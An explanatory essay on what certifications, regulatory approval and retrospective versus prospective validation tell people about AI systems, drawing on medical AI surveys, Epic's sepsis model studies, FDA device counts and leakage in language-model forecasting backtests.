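An endorsement is good evidence that a system works if a poor system probably wouldn't have received it. This requires an endorser who knows whether the system works, normally from testing it, and who would lose something by being wrong.

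Suppose a certifier charges $50,000 per program and would lose $2 million in later business if people found out that it had certified a poor one. If the chance of discovery is 10%, knowingly certifying a poor program costs it $200,000 on average, so it should refuse. If the chance is 1%, the average cost is only $20,000, so it gains $30,000 by agreeing, but the doctor can't tell from the seal which chance the certifier faced.

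A hospital that tests a program on its own patients and then uses it has seen how well the program works and has to deal with its mistakes. A famous doctor who appears in the program's advertisements may never have tested it and may not be affected when it makes mistakes.

Endorsements can also overlap, so a brochure with five logos may depend on a single test. Suppose half of all programs are good, and an endorser accepts every good one and one in ten of the poor ones. A program with its endorsement has a 91% chance of being good. A second endorser with the same standards and a separate test would raise that to 99%. But if the second endorser only read the first one's report, the chance is still 91%.

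Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had mixed feelings about developers certifying their own systems, and one wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

### Three thousand people with a rash

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Network Open) measured how much several kinds of endorsement matter to patients. In its conjoint experiment, 3,000 US adults imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical facility would photograph the rash, and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of hypothetical visits, picked one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. All the visits involved AI and cost the same, but six other features varied at random.

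| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | no clinician | +18.4 |
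| Representative US training data | no information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | no FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | no Mayo certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | no local certification | +7.8 |
| Disproportionately white, male and wealthy training data | no information about the data | no detectable change |

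When only one of the two visits had an FDA-approved AI, people picked that visit about 61% of the time, averaged over everything else that varied (an effect of 11.1 points). The figure was 68% for a clinician's presence and 58% for the local hospital's certificate. Trust ratings followed much the same pattern as the choices.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and that performing better than a specialist was nearly three times as important as FDA approval. That ratio is measured from an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. Moving from a general practitioner's level to a specialist's added only 5.7 points, about half the effect of FDA approval, and moving to better than a specialist's added 13.4. So among systems at least as good as a general practitioner, FDA approval counted for about as much as a large improvement in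 performance.

Approval affected people's choices even though they had also read how well the AI performed. They weren't told who had measured the performance, so approval may have made the claim easier to believe. If so, performance should have had a larger effect on choices when the AI was approved. The published estimates can't be used to test this because they average over all combinations of features. People may also have wanted someone to watch over the system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

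The local hospital's certificate had the smallest effect of the three, although a test on a hospital's own patients can reveal weaknesses that a distant test would miss. Bracic and colleagues say that local oversight may be the most relevant to individual patients. They add that hospitals differ greatly in the resources they have for it, so it isn't clear that respondents were wrong to give it less weight. None of the three endorsements, including "Certified by the local hospital," mentioned a test. The researchers chose the Mayo Clinic to represent national testing laboratories because its name is respected, and the name alone had the same effect as a federal regulator's approval.

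The result for biased training data is harder to interpret. People wanted representative data, yet they treated an AI with skewed data no worse than one that came with no information. Perhaps they took silence as a bad sign, since a maker with representative data has good reason to mention it. Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out. White people made up 62% of the sample, and some may have expected an AI trained mostly on white patients to work well for them.

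Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, ran a conjoint experiment on models that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The model's source, the amount of training data and the stated accuracy affected people's choices most. Several factors that commonly concern scholars mattered little to the public.

If people already know a model's accuracy, the amount of training data should make little difference to them. More data usually makes a model more accurate, but the accuracy figure already includes that gain. A large number of test cases would make the figure more reliable, and people may confuse test cases with training data. *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* (2019) found that people consistently preferred algorithms that used more data, in a survey that gave no accuracy figure and left terms such as "training features" undefined.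 The preference is easier to defend in that case, because the amount of data was one of the few clues they had.

### When patients can refuse the AI

The title of the University of Michigan's news release about the rash survey, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, overstates the findings. Everyone surveyed had to pick a visit with AI, so their choices don't show that they were willing to accept it. They also didn't insist on a doctor, since they picked about 41% of the visits that had no clinician.

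Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 US adults to imagine that their doctor suspected either leukaemia or sleep apnoea and wanted a second opinion. The doctor offered a choice between a human specialist and a clinic where an AI would make the diagnosis. In results weighted to represent the US population, 47% chose the AI clinic and 53% the specialist.

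The researchers also told some people that, according to their doctor, studies in leading journals had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. This multiplied the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 1.48, a rise of about 10 percentage points when opinion is otherwise evenly split. Some read that their doctor had been recommending the clinic to all patients for some time and that the nurse had already confirmed available appointments. This multiplied the odds by 1.25, a rise of about 6 points. A promise that trained counsellors at the clinic would listen to the patient raised the odds about as much as the doctor's recommendation. Statements that the makers had carefully designed and tested the AI to avoid racial or financial bias made no detectable difference.

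The statement about accuracy included a result, its source and a trusted person to pass it on. Roughly half of its readers still seem to have chosen the specialist, although they had just read that the specialist was less accurate. Before the survey, the researchers had interviewed 24 patients, and most of them also preferred to see only a cancer specialist after hearing that an AI laboratory was more accurate. Several thought the AI could make mistakes, and several trusted a human doctor more to fit treatment to their own situation.

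Nearly all the interviewed patients said they would rely heavily on their doctor to guide the choice. The 6-point effect in the survey is small by comparison, and part of it may come from the convenience of an available appointment. The doctor in the survey also gave no reason for recommending the clinic. A recommendation would be good evidence if the doctor had followed up hundreds of patients after their visits there, but not if the doctor simply liked the clinic.

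### What patients take from a label

Both surveys gave people short statements to compare. A longer label can include a study's result, the number of patients tested and the regulator's decision. Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, showed two such labels to 18 heart patients and asked them to think aloud. One was for AF Watch, an invented smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. It listed 84% accuracy in a study of 400,000 patients and clearance from the FDA. The other was for an invented tool that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. It listed a study of 1,000 patients and no FDA authorisation.

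Half the participants said the regulator's decision raised or lowered their trust. Many found the clearance term "510(k)" hard to understand but were reassured that the FDA had looked at the app. One man who read that the surgical tool had no authorisation said, "you've taken a lot of the wind out of my sails".

Some participants seemed to stop considering the technology once they saw that it had been approved. That could be a sensible shortcut if the approval covered everything they cared about, but Yoo and colleagues warn that people may wrongly assume approval means the training data are representative or the product carries no risk.

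Other participants looked for details that make a track record informative. Three mentioned the number of patients in the study as a reason for trust, and four wanted to know what would happen if the system made an error. One said she probably wouldn't trust anything below 75% accuracy. The label's "84%" was little help in applying that rule because it was a positive predictive value, meaning that the watch was right in 84 of every 100 cases where it reported an irregular heartbeat. A watch with the same score could still miss most of the people with the condition. Readers could find the share of cases detected only by pressing a "read more" button.

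The two labels differed in much more than FDA status, so these interviews can't show how much the approval mattered. They do suggest why an endorsement could have a large effect. It takes a few seconds to read and seems to make the rest of the label unnecessary.

### Certificates and proofs

Experiments that add a certificate to an otherwise identical system have produced mixed results. *Beyond Black Boxes* found in three studies that a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found almost no effect, even for a much stronger guarantee.

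In one study, 520 people imagined investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had a robo-advisor, a program that invests on a customer's behalf, with no information about its quality. A second group had a robo-advisor whose processes a reliable agency had certified as unbiased. A third had one with a mathematical proof that it took account of customers' investment preferences, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. Participants decided how much money to hand over and rated their trust.

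A proof of this kind, called formal verification, covers every possible input, whereas testing can miss a fault in a case that nobody tried. For example, a proof could establish that the program recommends a low-risk portfolio to every risk-averse customer, whatever else the customer enters. If a checking program finds an exception, it returns that case, and the developers have to fix the program.

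The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust, except that it changed how well people thought they understood the robo-advisor. The reported median investment was higher with the verified robo-advisor (€65,000 versus €50,000), but participants supposedly had €10,000 to invest, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their ratings substantially. One investment is poor evidence about an adviser, since good investments can lose money. But people who wanted to make money had some reason to ignore the certificate and the proof, because neither had anything to do with returns. A program can respect a customer's wish for low risk every time and still pick bad funds.

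Tausch and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. People who consider certificates important in general may still be influenced little by a particular one. The researchers suggest another possible explanation for weak effects: above a "tipping point", a system already seems trustworthy enough that a label adds nothing. This might explain why experiments disagree, but testing it would require varying the system's initial trustworthiness.

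What a certificate covers probably matters as well. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports that, in interviews, labels eased people's worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the system performed were harder to address. The labels also had a larger effect on trust and willingness to use AI when the stakes were high. It is reasonable to look for assurance then, but a label that covers only data protection gives none about accuracy.

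### Systems described as experts

None of these label experiments had people work through a series of cases with the system and decide each time whether to follow it. Older research on automation did, using the words "expert" and "novice" instead of a certificate. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes in detail the best-known example, an experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007). Participants screened 200 images of luggage for forbidden items with help from an adviser. The researchers varied whether the adviser was a person or a machine, whether it was described as "expert" or "novice", and whether it was right 70% or 90% of the time.

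Participants trusted the expert advisers more overall. When the machine was right 70% of the time, they followed the "expert" more than the "novice" at first. The gap shrank as they learned how accurate the machine was, and by the end they followed the "novice" more. They also believed the "novice" was more reliable than the equally accurate "expert". When the machine was right 90% of the time, they believed the "expert" was more reliable.

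It makes sense that the label's effect fades. After 200 cases, a user who kept count would know the machine's accuracy to within about 6 points either way, so the label would add very little. The reversal is harder to justify, because users should expect the same accuracy from two machines with the same record. Spain's explanation is that people expect near-perfect performance from an expert and are more forgiving of a novice's errors. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005) reports that when "expert" machines made errors, reliance on them dropped significantly compared with reliance on "expert" humans. Users may therefore rely less on a mediocre system if its maker oversells it than if its maker describes it modestly.

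The initial advantage sometimes fades rather than reversing. Spain also describes a warehouse simulation by Mayer (2008) in which people who had read that the system would perform well depended on it more during the first session than people who had read that it would perform badly. By the end, the two groups no longer differed.

A label's effect should last longer where users can't check the answers. Spain's own experiment partly supports this. He asked 115 people to find hidden military targets in radar images with help from an "expert" or "novice" system. The label influenced trust and how often people followed the advice, particularly when the images were poor. People with the "expert" system were also more likely to report targets that weren't there.

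In an experiment by Dijkstra (1999), people deciding three law cases relied too much on an "expert" computer system that was always wrong, even though they also had notes from a lawyer that were always right. Spain points out that nobody in the experiment saw the same system under a more modest name. The word "expert" may therefore have had no effect on how much people relied on the system.

### From choosing a system to following it

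The rash survey and the luggage experiment measured different decisions. A patient who prefers an FDA-approved AI is deciding which system to use, while a luggage screener is deciding whether to accept a particular answer. An endorsement could strongly affect the first decision and have very little effect on the second, especially once users have seen the system work.

Bracic and colleagues' survey captured patients' choices rather than abstract statements about what matters to them, its lead author says in the University of Michigan's release. That is an advantage over asking people to rate the importance of FDA approval, since respondents can rate every item as important. However, the choices were about imaginary visits, with all six features laid out side by side. Patients rarely get such information in practice, as the researchers acknowledge, so the endorsements were much more noticeable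 than they would be in a clinic.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments on medical AI. The system's performance ranked first in 17 of the 30 uses covered. The review cites an estimate that such experiments correctly predict more than 93% of real choices. In the pooled health studies described earlier, however, the surveys were much worse at predicting who would refuse an option than who would take it up.

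People can also express distrust of algorithms yet follow their advice. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including lawyers and judges. In written comments, they were sceptical of algorithms. Yet when forecasting whether offenders would commit another crime, they used an algorithm's advice more than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When deciding whether to issue a warrant, they relied on facial recognition more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. For sentencing, they used an algorithm's advice about as much as a judge's, but relied most on prosecutors or an experienced probation officer.

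These results may be compatible. A lawyer can seriously doubt an algorithm and doubt an anonymous informant even more. Her comments reflect her view of the algorithm in general, while the experiment compares it with the alternatives.

Choosing an adviser is closest to relying on it when people have two at once and must decide which to follow. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, gave people a human and an automated adviser for choosing a military convoy's route. The descriptions of the advisers' expertise strongly affected trust, and trust strongly predicted which adviser people relied on. People favoured the human unless the machine was described as far more expert. A patient with one diagnosis from an app and another from her doctor faces a similar choice, and she may never find out which was right.

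## Retrospective and prospective validation, and why their results differ

Certificates and accuracy figures usually depend on tests, which developers usually run on old records. Systems often do worse on new cases. The drop can be large or too small to detect, and a careful developer can remove some of its causes without waiting for new cases.

### What makes a test prospective

A retrospective test uses cases whose outcomes are already on file. In a prospective test, the developer fixes the system and records its answers before anyone knows the outcomes. The developer of the X-ray program, for example, might freeze it on 1 March, run it on every chest X-ray the hospital takes from then on, and compare its answers with the diagnoses doctors eventually reach. She also has to fix in advance the cut-off at which the program reports pneumonia. Otherwise she could wait for the results and pick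 whichever cut-off worked best.

Where the test cases come from is a separate question. If the program learned from X-rays taken in Boston, there are four possible tests:

| | Internal: same hospitals as the training data | External: other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | archived Boston X-rays kept out of training | archived X-rays from Lagos |
| Prospective | next month's patients in Boston | next month's patients in Lagos |

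All four measure accuracy rather than benefit to patients. Establishing benefit ideally takes a randomized trial. Old records are a particularly poor substitute for a trial when a system recommends treatments, because they show how patients did on the treatment they received, which may not be the one the system would have recommended.

### Cases that are hard to classify

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a model that estimates a patient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model gave adult inpatients at the University of Michigan a daily score that only the researchers could see. The test was prospective, and it was also internal, because the model had been trained on the same hospital's patients from earlier years. It measured only accuracy, because scores hidden from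 doctors and nurses couldn't change anyone's care.

A backtest asks a language model to forecast an event that has already happened, using only information from before the event. If the event came after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, the model shouldn't have seen the answer. The test is still retrospective, although it resembles a prospective one, because the answers already exist and people who could know them chose the questions and set up the model's access to information.

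A developer can also lock a model, wait, and later score it on the records that have built up since. Ötles and colleagues did this too, with the same patients as in the silent run. The model can't have learned from those patients, so this test is safer than most retrospective ones. It is still retrospective, because the outcomes were already on file and the hospital had time to complete and correct the records.

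Researchers don't label such tests consistently. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that hundreds of US hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) calls the study retrospective, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists it as prospective. Epic Systems, which makes the program, had finalised it before these patients arrived, but the researchers analysed hospital stays that were already over. By the definition above, the label depends on whether the program calculated its scores during those stays, from the data available at the time.

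### Leaked answers

A retrospective score means little if the system could find the answers, and the best-measured example is forecasting with language models. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers searched Google for background on each question, asking only for pages from before it opened, and had a language model check nearly 39,000 pages for later information. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. When they searched with DuckDuckGo instead, the figure was 55%.

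The date filters fail because web pages change. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating, and a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024.

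El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. With clean pages the model scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages at all. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the model scored 0.108.

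This is close to a worst case, because the researchers picked questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, and they showed the model only the leaky pages. In a real search, the model would have found about five of them among more than seventy clean ones.

Developers have tried to prevent these leaks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a second language model that flags search results containing later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, a similar checker, date limits on other data tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. But a filter can't restore the original version of a page, which might have misled the forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) add that today's search engines rank old pages by what has since become important. When they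 searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a developer can use that question in a 2025 backtest only because she has died. A model that has the test date can therefore infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set and at least 10% in another had a similar flaw. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

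Stated training cutoffs aren't fully reliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October.

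### The best of twenty models

Developers usually try many versions of a model and report the best one. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on its own set of 200 cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 70 + 1.87 × 3.2 = 76%. The developer can truthfully report that this version got 152 of 200 cases right, but it will be right on only 70% of new cases because its higher score was due to chance.

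The inflation grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of cases:

| Models tried, all truly 70% accurate | Best score on 200 cases | Best score on 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 74% | 71% |
| 20 | 76% | 72% |
| 100 | 78% | 73% |

In practice, a developer would probably test all twenty models on the same 200 cases. Their scores would tend to rise and fall together, so the best would stand out less. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would average about 74%. The models would probably also differ in true accuracy, so the winner would keep part of its lead on new cases. If true accuracy varied between models as much as scores vary by chance, the best of the twenty would score about 79% and be right about 74% of the time on new cases.

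A fresh set of archived cases, like a prospective test, would bring the winner's score back to 70%, provided the developer used those cases only once. But she can go back to an archive as often as she likes, and a reader can't tell how often she did. A prospective score would be just as inflated if she ran all twenty models silently on live patients and reported the best result.

Forecasting tests can also mislead because many questions can depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about US politics in 2025, asked in 2023. A model that answers them all as if one particular candidate will win the presidency has an even chance of an excellent score. If several models do this, one of them will probably beat a more careful forecaster, even in a prospective test.

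### Records that are cleaner than real use

A nurse who measures a patient's temperature at noon may not enter it until the end of her shift, and may then record the time as noon. Someone who looks at the record a year later will see a reading that a program running at one o'clock could not have used. Test results also arrive late, and staff later correct mistakes in the record.

Ötles and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their main yardstick was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who gets the infection than to one who doesn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They scored the same model three times:

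| Patients | Source of the records | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | research database, after the fact | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | live hospital data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The total drop in AUROC from the retrospective test to the prospective one was 0.011, and the middle row splits it in two:

drop = change over time + change of records = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

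The model did slightly better on the later patients than on the earlier ones when it had the database records, but worse when it had only the live records. Medication history seems to have mattered most. In the first half of the year, replacing the live medication data with the database version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system also failed to run on 10 days.

All these differences in AUROC are small enough to be chance. The 95% range for the total drop runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes zero. A decline was easier to see in a more practical measure, the share of patients flagged as high-risk who got the infection. It fell from 3.6% in the first year to 2.6% in the second, so doctors would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one case, instead of 28.

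Ötles and colleagues conclude that the records were the main cause of the gap, but this holds only for the AUROC. The Brier score worsened almost entirely between the two years. Both Brier scores are hard to interpret because they are very poor. Only 0.7% of patients got the infection in the second year, and a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.7% would have scored about 0.007. The model could rank patients by risk, but its scores were far too high to use as probabilities.

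### Later patients in other hospitals

Hospitals change their equipment, their procedures and the mix of patients they treat. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic based its sepsis program on patients from 2013 to 2015. The 2021 study tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in the study it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the program caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

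The passage of time is only one possible reason for the gap. The test was also external, with patients from a different health system, and the two tests defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes. One of the researchers calls these "imprecise" in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

Another possible reason is a medical form of leakage. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the program used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the program was partly repeating their diagnosis. A prospective test has the same problem unless researchers exclude alerts that come after the doctor suspects an infection.

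Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of several Epic programs and compared them with the AUROCs that Epic reported:

| What the program predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

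The sepsis program's results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across patient groups, so even a pooled figure is a poor guide to how well it would perform at a particular hospital.

These comparisons mix the effect of new cases with the effect of new places, but the data on the deterioration program allow a rough check. Six of its outside results were prospective and nine were retrospective, and the simple average was 0.78 for both. This evidence is weak because three of the prospective results covered only covid patients, but it fits the mechanisms above. A hospital that tests someone else's finished program on its own archive can't pick the best of twenty versions, and the program normally wasn't developed on those patients' data. Much of the inflation in retrospective results may therefore come from developers testing their own models.

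A prospective result can also match the developer's figure. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version of its sepsis program, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, these figures fell by at most 0.03, so the program wasn't mainly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

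This test was easier than the first version's. Each health system had already tuned the program on its own past patients, so the test wasn't fully external. It also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the program doesn't give usable scores in the first hour without a blood count. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, higher than at Michigan in 2021. Despite the program's high AUROC, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

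### How many medical devices have had a prospective test

By December 2025, the FDA had authorized 1,357 medical devices that use AI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found registered trials for 34 of these devices, 30 with a prospective design. Only 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices had one. Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy, and three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

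This count misses tests not registered as trials, and researchers who read the FDA's public summaries find more. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found prospective studies for 53 of 903 devices (6%), including randomized studies for 12. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found prospective studies for 33 of 717 radiology devices (5%).

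*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 medical device summaries. The share describing a prospective test stayed at about 10% over the years, while the share describing tests at several sites rose from 20% to more than 50%. Makers seem to have become more willing to test in new places than to wait for new patients. The 10% is approximate because the model disagreed with human readers on 3% to 10% of the devices they checked. In one disagreement, the maker had run its prospective test on artificial samples.

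The true share could be higher, because many summaries don't state the study design. Windecker and colleagues found no stated design for 259 of the 505 devices with a clinical study. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 305 devices whose summaries did state how the makers had collected the data. The data were purely retrospective for 252 of these devices and at least partly prospective for the other 53, or 17%.

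It isn't clear that devices with prospective tests have fewer problems later. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 devices that makers had recalled at least once. Those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those with a retrospective test and 2.0 for those with a prospective one. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one.

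Whether a device was tested may therefore matter more than the type of test, but recalls are a crude measure of whether an algorithm works. In the same data, makers had recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2% of those that were purely software, so many recalls probably had nothing to do with accuracy.

### Slow results and moving targets

Validation results can arrive years after a program is released. Epic released the second version of its sepsis program in 2022. The four health systems collected their data between August 2023 and March 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program in the meantime. Validation takes longer when the outcome is rare, because it takes time to collect enough cases. Ötles and colleagues followed live patients for a year and recorded 26,864 hospital stays but only 188 infections,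 which left the AUROC uncertain by about 0.03 either way.

By the time a test ends, the developer may have replaced the model. The first version of the sepsis program came out in 2018, the Michigan test in 2021 and the second version in 2022. The Michigan results were still useful, because more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Developers tend to replace language models sooner, and a live forecasting test can take months or years. Retrospective tests give an answer the same day, so developers will keep using them to choose between versions. One compromise is to save copies of web pages before the outcomes are known and run later backtests on those copies. This avoids using pages that have since been updated, but it doesn't remove the bias from choosing questions or ranking pages with hindsight.

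When doctors can see a system's answers, a prospective test also measures how the doctors respond to them. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents the sepsis, the alert will count as a false alarm. If doctors ignore a good system, a study of patient outcomes will find no benefit.

### The circle between validation and reliance

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a circular problem that earlier researchers had also noticed. Clinicians won't follow an AI system until a credible study shows that it works, but the study can't succeed unless clinicians follow the system.

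In one experiment, researchers gave 24 intensive-care clinicians the records of real sepsis patients and advice from the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody had tested the system prospectively. Several clinicians said their trust would depend on the published evidence, and one wanted to see a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing better outcomes. The clinicians chose the same treatment as the system about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

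Suppose 20% of patients die without the system's advice, and a patient's risk falls to 15% whenever a clinician replaces her own plan with the system's. If clinicians would have agreed with the system anyway in 33% of cases, following it every time would change the other 67% and reduce deaths by 0.67 × 5 = 3.4 percentage points. If agreement rises only to 42%, the system changes 9% of treatments and reduces deaths by 0.45 points. A randomized trial would need about 2,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect, and about 120,000 in each group for the smaller one. A trial of ordinary size would probably miss the smaller effect, and clinicians would then have another reason to ignore the system.

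Two of the clinicians suggested checking whether patients do better when their doctors accept the system's advice. This comparison would be cheaper than a trial, but it could easily mislead. In the experiment, clinicians were more willing to accept surprising advice for patients who seemed stable. Such patients are more likely to survive whatever their doctors do, so the system would look better than it is.

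It is also hard to say what counts as following the system. Half of the clinicians often took only part of its advice, for example by giving the fluid but not the drug, or by waiting a couple of hours to see if the drug was needed. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that validation studies need to measure partial and delayed acceptance.

Systems that diagnose or predict are easier to validate before doctors rely on them, because researchers can run them silently and check their accuracy. For systems that recommend treatment, a silent run can't show whether the treatment would have worked, because nobody gives it. A trial could require clinicians to follow the recommendations, but many would object without earlier evidence. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest testing recommendations separately for particular types of patient and introducing them in stages, so that clinicians only have to accept a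 few well-supported recommendations at a time.

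## Whether people tell strong validation from weak

The clinicians in the sepsis experiment said they wanted published evidence before they would trust an AI system, but that doesn't show whether better evidence would change their decisions. An experiment could test this by varying the quality of the evidence while keeping the system's results the same. Few experiments do so, and most vary the accuracy figure or the endorser instead.

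### Internal and external tests on a label

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, included the quality of validation in a conjoint experiment. They asked 340 US adults to imagine that their clinician had recommended a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Participants saw 16 pairs of labels for such apps. For each pair, they chose the app they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways, each with two versions:

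| Information on the label | Versions compared | Change in chance of being trusted (points) | Change in chance of being used (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | mentioned or not | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Performance | high or low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Oversight by a clinician | mentioned or not | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care | mentioned or not | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing | opt-in or opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
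| Endorsement by experts | mentioned or not | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| Validation | external or internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Safety checks | proactive or reactive | not detectable | not detectable |

The effect of external validation on trust has a 95% range of 0.9 to 4.6 points, so it is probably real but small.

The same people also rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how patients usually encounter a new device. In these ratings, external validation made no detectable difference to whether people believed the label, trusted the app's results, had doubts, wanted a second opinion or intended to use the app. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. If opinion about using the app were evenly split, the 95% range for the effect of external validation would run from a drop of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 6. Regulatory approval clearly increased intention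 to use the app, raising the odds of a higher rating by 73%.

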